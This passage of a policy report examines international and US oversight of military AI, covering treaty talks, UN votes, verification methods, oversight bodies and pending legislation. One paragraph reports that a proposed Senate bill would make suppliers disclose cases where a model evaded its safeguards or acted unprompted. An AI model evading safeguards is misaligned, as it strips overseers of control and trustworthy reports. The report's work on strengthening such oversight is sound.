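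The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its 20 principles, according to a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

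The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and staff training. States are also meant to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which each state judges for itself.

China and the United States declined to sign the joint declaration on military use of AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some other countries hesitate too. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that had endorsed the text by July, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not India or Israel.

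### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
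| Nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution on military AI, which matters most for software such as Maven because it covers more than autonomous weapons. In *UNGA 1C80*, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament argued that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands and do the opposite in the wrong ones.

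An earlier version of the 2025 resolution had asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect states' views. Thirty-one member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Bruun and her colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI. Guterres recommended a dedicated process for the wider subject, and the 2025 resolution took a small step towards one by setting up three days of informal exchanges.

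States met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, but the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Participants discussed Maven's use in Iran and the risk that faster targeting leaves less time for human judgement. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the only broad agreement was that more talks would be useful.

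*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies a chance to merge the separate summits and declarations into one forum open to every state. It predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks closest to producing a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Separate protocols under the convention ban or restrict particular weapons, and members adopted the most recent one in 2003. A group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017.

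The group agrees that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. Support has grown for a two-tier structure, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and limit the rest. States still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is and which weapons belong in each tier.

India, Japan and Singapore want the definition of an autonomous weapon to require that it identify possible targets, select one and engage it. They fear that a looser wording would cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland think selection already includes identification. Some missiles fly to an area and attack anything that emits a certain radar signal. Under the stricter wording, a manufacturer could argue that such a missile only matches a signal that people chose in advance, so it identifies nothing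 and the rules do not apply.

China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insist on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate. Most states would drop it, because it might exempt a weapon that injures people or destroys equipment without killing anyone. The Red Cross suggested keeping the word but adding a statement that such weapons are not excluded, and Israel and the United States gave the proposal initial support.

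The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" has won wide support since the group's Dutch chair introduced it. It allows a ship's missile defences to operate with less supervision than a drone over a city would need. But Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross think existing law requires human control, whereas the United States regards the idea as useful guidance on how to comply with that law.

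The group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the convention's review conference in November had to decide what came next. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a year earlier.

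The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its final document instead asks the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after that whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate, although campaigners count 98 states that support a treaty or are open to one.

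The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator.

The Swiss have a point, because the previous mandate asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument" and the experts will now draft the instrument itself. But any member can still block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or leave the UN altogether, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Leaving could mean a treaty without China, Russia and the United States, which never joined either of those two.

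### Why the largest powers resist

The United States supported the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the second a year later, saying the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for AI dominance. In Geneva, American diplomats prefer voluntary norms to treaty bans. That fits the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, which regulates autonomous weapons without prohibiting them.

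Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It has also raised procedural objections.

China's position is harder to classify. It abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons but neither opposed nor abstained on the one about military AI. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they are active. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still keep nearly every weapon it is likely to build.

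Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, not automated targeting. The disagreement over human control helps their case. Austria and Pakistan think the law already requires human control and the United States thinks it does not, so existing law can hardly be clear enough to settle the question alone.

The opponents' best argument against a treaty is that a state that obeyed it might respond more slowly than a rival that cheated, and might never be able to prove the cheating.

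### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not define control or include any way to verify it. A formal meeting on AI risks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva that May had produced no joint result. It is unclear whether later contacts between the two governments have added anything to the Lima statement.

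The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that informs it. Suppose an early-warning system reports 20 incoming missiles, and a language model summarises the data for a president but leaves out a note about a faulty sensor. If the president then orders a launch, the order complies with the statement because a human made the decision.

The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 went further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' record of the vote. That would cover the early-warning software. Klare explains that experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to a hasty launch.

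Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although each has separately promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. One reason may be the demand's breadth. Modern communications networks route messages and filter signals automatically, and a government could fairly ask what human control of every component would mean. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, took the opposition as a sign of "grave danger". A vote on a narrower text about warning data and launch recommendations would show whether these governments object to the wording or to outside rules of any kind.

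### Coordination among allies

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, among them lawfulness, traceability and "governability", which includes the ability to switch a system off. Each member applies the principles to its own forces. The alliance also shares software, and in 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its command staff.

Allies that share software each keep their own legal duties. If a British aircraft attacked a target that American software had ranked, Britain would still have to take the precautions required by Additional Protocol I, which it has ratified and the United States has not. British lawyers would want to know how old the data was and whether a model had written the summary in the target's file. Allies that use the same platform could agree to attach this information to every target they pass on. They already trust one another with secrets, so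 they could start much sooner than rivals could.

The Five Eyes intelligence partners have published joint advice on how to protect AI systems from attack. It isn't public whether they label the machine-written summaries they share with one another. Such labels would help analysts avoid counting the same source twice.

### Exemptions in civilian AI law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A contractor that builds targeting software for an army is therefore exempt. But if a company sells the same system to both an army and a police force, the Act applies to it. If an army lends an exempt system to the police, the Act covers the police's use of it.

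The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights.

These gaps exist partly for legal reasons. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its work. Governments were also reluctant to let a consumer-product regulator examine a spy agency's software. But the exemptions do not replace the duties they remove. Under the EU law, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans must keep records and arrange human oversight, while an intelligence agency that uses it to decide whom to watch does not have to do either.

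The UN made the same division in 2025 when it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI, both limited to non-military uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, describes military applications as an important part of AI safety but leaves them out.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is unlikely to provide much oversight of military AI. The Next Web reported that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The US government did not sign, so the Call places no duty on the Pentagon. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but a supplier can't share an alert about an incident on a classified network if it never learns of the incident or isn't allowed to discuss it.

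### Why decision support falls between these efforts

The table shows how each effort applies to the software in the earlier example, which proposes 40 targets that an officer approves, and to a model that summarises intercepted calls.

| Effort | Does it cover the target list? | Does it cover the intelligence summary? | Is it legally binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Political Declaration | Yes | Yes, in the armed forces | No |
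| A Coruña principles | Probably | Unclear | No |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Yes, as a topic | Partly | No |
| Geneva talks | No, because the officer selects | No | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Only if a state chooses | Yes, for states that ratify it |

The binding laws exclude both tools, and only voluntary efforts clearly cover the target list. A treaty from Geneva would not change this unless negotiators extended it beyond autonomous weapons, because the software falls outside that definition if a commander approves every proposal, even if each approval takes only seconds.

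Fudan University points out that a frontier model can shape the use of force even though militaries may not buy it as a weapon. Most international efforts on military AI address armed forces, so they are even less likely to cover civilian intelligence services such as the CIA. States also have good reasons to keep their intelligence methods out of international talks.

The law of armed conflict still applies to any attack that follows, but it doesn't require a state to tell others what software it used or how carefully anyone checked the result.

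### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control has worked best with things inspectors can count. A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could also inspect each other's bases up to 18 times a year.

An AI model is a file that fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has it can copy it within minutes, so an inspector who saw one copy deleted could not know how many others existed. A technician can also change a setting on a drone so that it attacks without waiting for an operator's approval, and the drone will look the same from outside.

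Access to the software would be of limited help to inspectors. They would have to test the model, and a state could install a different version after they left. They would also need to see the model's instructions and the databases it uses, but giving a rival all this access would show it how to deceive the system.

Inspectors would find it even harder to check whether an officer really considered a target. Fudan University argues that human judgement is meaningful only if operators have enough information and time, real power to refuse, and traceable records. A camera could show that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator had any of these.

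### What states could check

States could most easily start by exchanging their rules on who may approve a target, how operators qualify and when a new model version needs another legal review. This would reveal few technical secrets, and the A Coruña principles already encourage part of it. The rules would show only what a state has told its forces to do. But if they require a second person to check old target data, other governments and the state's own courts can ask after a strike whether that check took place.

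Test records provide better evidence, but publishing full results would reveal a model's weaknesses to enemies. A government could instead disclose how many tests it ran, what kinds of conditions they covered and who had the power to reject the system. Allies could also repeat some of each other's tests.

Logs of individual strikes are too sensitive to share routinely, but cryptography can make later changes to them detectable without revealing their contents. A program can reduce any file to a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if someone alters a single character. After each strike, a command could record the data it used, the model's version, the recommendation and the name of the person who approved it. It would keep this log secret and send only the hash to a neutral body. If the strike later turned out to have hit a school, investigators could check the log against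 the hash to see whether anyone had altered it. Numbering the logs would also reveal whether any were missing.

The method can't show that a log was truthful when the command wrote it, and it works only if the state eventually discloses the log. After Minab, the Pentagon did not publish its own investigation, so expecting any government to hand such a log to an enemy would be optimistic. The method could more realistically be used in inquiries by a country's own parliament or an ally.

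**Incident notices** would let states warn one another about a fault before it causes a second accident. There is little civilian practice to build on, since Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Armed forces have a further reason to stay silent, because an enemy who learns that a model misreads a certain kind of radar will know which radar to use. Allies with the same supplier have the strongest motive to share such warnings, since their systems probably have the same fault.

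**Hotlines** require the least trust. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules and signals to keep their ships and aircraft from provoking each other by accident. A similar arrangement for AI could include standard wording for reporting an unintended attack and a named office on each side that answers at any hour. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, players never learned that an opponent's escalation had been accidental, information that a hotline call could supply.

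A government could also lie over the hotline and blame its software for an attack it had ordered. The other side would therefore look for actions that are hard to fake, such as grounding the drones involved or pulling back the unit that launched them. States could agree in advance which steps should follow a call, without revealing how their models work.

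## Oversight in the United States: who can check these uses

Foreign inspectors cannot examine American targeting software, so any outside check on it has to come from American institutions. Seven kinds of institution can ask about a military or intelligence use of AI, but few can stop one, and most learn of it only afterwards, if at all.

| Body | How it usually learns of a use | What it can order |
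| --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional committees | Reports, briefings, leaks | Testimony and documents; Congress can also cut off money or change the law |
| Inspectors general | Complaints, their own audits | Documents, but they can only recommend changes |
| Government Accountability Office | Requests from Congress | Most records, but it can only recommend changes |
| Operational test office | Major programmes that it oversees | A better test plan, but not a halt to a programme |
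| Surveillance court | Government applications and reports of violations | Limits on surveillance, or an end to it |
| Privacy oversight board | Its own reviews of counterterrorism programmes | Nothing, it can only recommend changes |
| Ordinary courts | A lawsuit or a prosecution | An end to an unlawful use, if the case can go ahead |

### Congress

Congress's armed services and intelligence committees have the widest powers, and their members can see classified material. Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Neither rule expressly requires anyone to say which AI models the agencies or forces used.

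*The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), argues that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts from Congress, such as which AI systems it is adopting and whether they are safe. The military's AI inventories are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023. This secrecy makes it hard for committee staff to ask good questions about tools they may not know exist.

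A congressional committee normally needs the support of its majority to issue a subpoena. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026, so the Democratic senators who demanded the findings on Minab could not subpoena them without Republican support.

Congress also controls funding, including officials' travel budgets. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would restrict some officials' travel until they deliver reports or meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Two of its sections would limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, a post held by Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic (Bill Sponsor, 2026, *Senate Bill 4784*). Losing travel funds is a mild penalty, but it doesn't hurt troops the way cutting a programme they rely on would.

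### Auditors and testers

The Pentagon's **inspector general** can demand documents and takes complaints from staff. An officer who saw someone misuse a model on a classified network would probably report it there first. The defence secretary can block an inquiry that needs access to operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found that they had been dismissed unlawfully but did not reinstate them. That September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an end to anonymous complaints, which could silence people on small secret programmes. The inspector general's office still published critical findings in December 2025 about Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal, even though he had declined an interview.

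The **Government Accountability Office** (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. It can see most Pentagon records but can't go to court to enforce a request about foreign intelligence activities. In 2020 it warned about the target database later used for the Minab strike, but it had no power to make the Defense Intelligence Agency fix it. Its head, the comptroller general, finished a 15-year term in December 2025, leaving the agency under an acting head.

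The **Director of Operational Test and Evaluation** checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions and reports to the secretary and Congress. Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 in May 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to expand the office's duties to include checking that autonomous and AI systems still work against an enemy who adapts.

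The test office's methods work better for ships and aircraft, whose designs change slowly, than for language models. With half its former staff, the office would struggle to repeat a full test every time a supplier replaced a model.

### Judges and the privacy board

The surveillance court reviews only surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it has no authority over target lists or data that an agency buys. Its judges usually hear from the government alone, although they can appoint an outside lawyer to argue the other side. They depend heavily on the government to report its own violations. But the court can refuse to approve an agency's procedures, and in March 2026 it objected to search filters at several agencies.

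The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read secret files on counterterrorism programmes, but other intelligence work is largely outside its remit. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. That left one member, but it needs three to act as a board. Its staff produced its 2026 report on Section 702.

Ordinary courts can issue binding orders, but judges rarely review a choice of target. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that US officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owner sued, arguing that the United States had made a mistake. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case without deciding whether he was right, because it treated the decision to strike as a political question. Families from Minab would probably face the same obstacle.

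People who sue over suspected secret surveillance must show that it affects them. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from lawyers and journalists who could not prove that the government would intercept their calls. Anthropic did not have this problem in its lawsuits, because Hegseth had announced his measures against it on X. Courts are therefore much more useful to suppliers than to people whom an agency watches or attacks.

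### The October bill on frontier suppliers

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

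Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a dangerous flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it is material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

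The bill's security guidance, by contrast, would be voluntary. An amendment to the House defence bill, offered in June by the Texas Republican Ronny Jackson, shows what such guidance might contain. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists staff vetting, access controls and monitoring for espionage, and states that contractors do not have to adopt any of them. If the Senate bill took the same approach, a company might have to disclose that too many employees can copy its weights, but not have to reduce the number. The Pentagon could still require the company to do so in its next contract.

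The bill would cover all the main suppliers if officials calculate the $100 million using the ceilings of the 2025 agreements. Some suppliers might not be covered for years if officials count actual payments instead.

The two sponsors describe different problems. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks spoke of adversaries who steal technology. The reported duties fit Banks's description better, because they fall on the companies and would not limit how the Pentagon uses a model. Gillibrand's own bill from June had similar deadlines for companies but would also have barred most autonomous lethal systems, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). She may have accepted a narrower bill to gain a Republican partner.

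It is unclear whether any committee has voted on the October bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes working on insider-threat reporting in the annual defence authorisation act. That act would be the most promising route into law, since Congress passes one every year.

### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027

The act was still not law on 8 December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, and a vote to take up the Senate's version failed that month. On 8 December the House committee released a version that Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calls final. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers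 released versions that day. The provisions below come from the versions the two armed services committees approved in June, and the December text may have changed or dropped any of them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It omits the ban Gillibrand proposed in June on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Another section would set requirements for the sourcing of AI outputs, which could help an analyst trace a claim in an AI-written summary. The committee also wants the comptroller general to examine the Pentagon's use of non-disclosure agreements and its protection of whistleblowers.

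The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would set up a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. It would also order a review of the rules on autonomous weapons and on "AI-enabled targeting or planning systems", though the review could leave those rules unchanged. The quoted phrase appears to cover software that proposes a list of targets for an officer to approve, which the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons largely does not cover.

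The October bill would require companies to report to the Pentagon, while the two defence bills would require military units to report incidents within it. An internal record could help engineers notice that two commands had the same fault, but it would provide outside oversight only if Congress or an inspector general could read it. The Arms Control Association also found the Senate text less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

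### A register that hides the contents but not the entry

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of record, in which organisations would enter every consequential AI decision before anyone acts on it. Each entry would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards.

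An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see only that it exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what the outcome was. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object without fear. Officials could keep the contents of an entry secret but not its existence, and anyone who withheld something would have to give a reason and a time limit.

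Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote the proposal for AI developers and organisations that use their models, not for armed forces in particular. It could also help with oversight of military uses, because outsiders can't ask for a secret file they don't know exists. A numbered entry would let a senator or judge at least request a specific document.

### One imagined use

In a hypothetical case, a general approves an agent on 1 March that is built on a commercial model and ranks newly found targets. A major on the general's staff has warned in writing that the agent sometimes treats old records as current. On 10 May the supplier finds the same fault in its own tests and judges it material. On 2 June the command strikes a building the agent ranked highly, which turns out to be a clinic.

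| Event | October bill | Register: the supervisor sees | Register: the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March, approval | Nothing about this use | The evidence, the major's warning and the general's answer | An entry with the general's name and a note that someone objected |
| 10 May, fault found | A report to the Pentagon by 17 May | Nothing, unless someone reconsiders the approval | Nothing, unless someone reconsiders the approval |
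| 2 June, strike | Nothing, if the supplier never learns of it | The outcome and the records behind it | The outcome, and a review of the decision |

Under the October bill, the Pentagon would learn of the fault 16 days before the strike, but the report might go to a security office that doesn't know which commands use the agent. The register would show whether anyone looked at the general's approval again during those 16 days. The Senate's incident record would probably gain an entry, but only after the strike and only if the command recognised the agent's part in it.

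The register depends on honest entries. If the major had raised the problem only in conversation, the general could have recorded that nobody objected. The register also needs a supervisor, who Rosenbacke and colleagues say should be able to stop a system. No existing body outside the chain of command could reliably do that in time to prevent a strike. An inspector general comes closest to filling the role because they can read secret files, but the defence secretary could block the inquiry.

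### Delay, leaks, lost advantage and the president's authority

Officers may object that paperwork would slow operations in a war. The October bill would hardly do so, because its duties fall on companies, but a register could. At 340 targets a day, the average in the Iran campaign, a five-minute entry for each target would take about 28 hours of staff time a day, or the work of four people. A large headquarters could staff that, but a crew facing a missile launcher about to fire would not have five minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record the standing instructions that agents carry out, so a command could enter its general approval in advance and let software log the individual strikes.

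The risk of leaks is more serious. A sudden rise in public entries from one command could warn an enemy of an attack, and naming a general could make that person a target. Publishing entries some months late, with an office instead of a name, would reduce both risks but weaken accountability somewhat. The October bill has a similar weakness, because the Pentagon would hold a list of the people with access to the weights of several leading models, and that list would be extremely useful to a foreign spy.

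Reporting duties could also reduce the United States' advantage if they discouraged companies from working with the Pentagon or looking for faults. A company that would have to report every material fault within a week has a reason to classify fewer faults as material. But the Pentagon doesn't benefit from being unaware of a weakness, which an enemy may discover first. Random checks of how companies classify faults would address the problem better than dropping the duty.

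The Constitution gives Congress control of military spending and the power to make rules for the armed forces, though defenders of executive power can point out that it also makes the president commander in chief. A duty to record or report decisions should be fairly easy to defend in court because it leaves those decisions with the commander. Giving an outside supervisor the power to stop a strike would be much harder to defend. Commanders may still fear that a record will invite unfair criticism after an honest mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a review should judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not how it turned out, in which case a good record would protect the commander.

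### A survey of practitioners

Many people who work in national security seem more cautious than the Pentagon's leaders. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The project sought out policymakers, military planners and technical experts.

A majority of respondents thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at least as high as the most they would personally accept. For example, someone in that majority might estimate the risk at 5% but accept only 1%. Respondents wanted to balance speed and safety, leaning towards caution, and would not prioritise highly autonomous general-purpose systems. They disagreed on whether anyone would notice a loss of control over AI before it mattered.

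Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Experts who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may worry about it more than colleagues who decline. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The questions about catastrophe concern future systems more than Maven or GenAI.mil, so the answers are weak evidence of how respondents would judge the October bill.

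Respondents also agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. That finding deserves more weight than their estimates of catastrophe, because many of them know the institutions involved from their own work.
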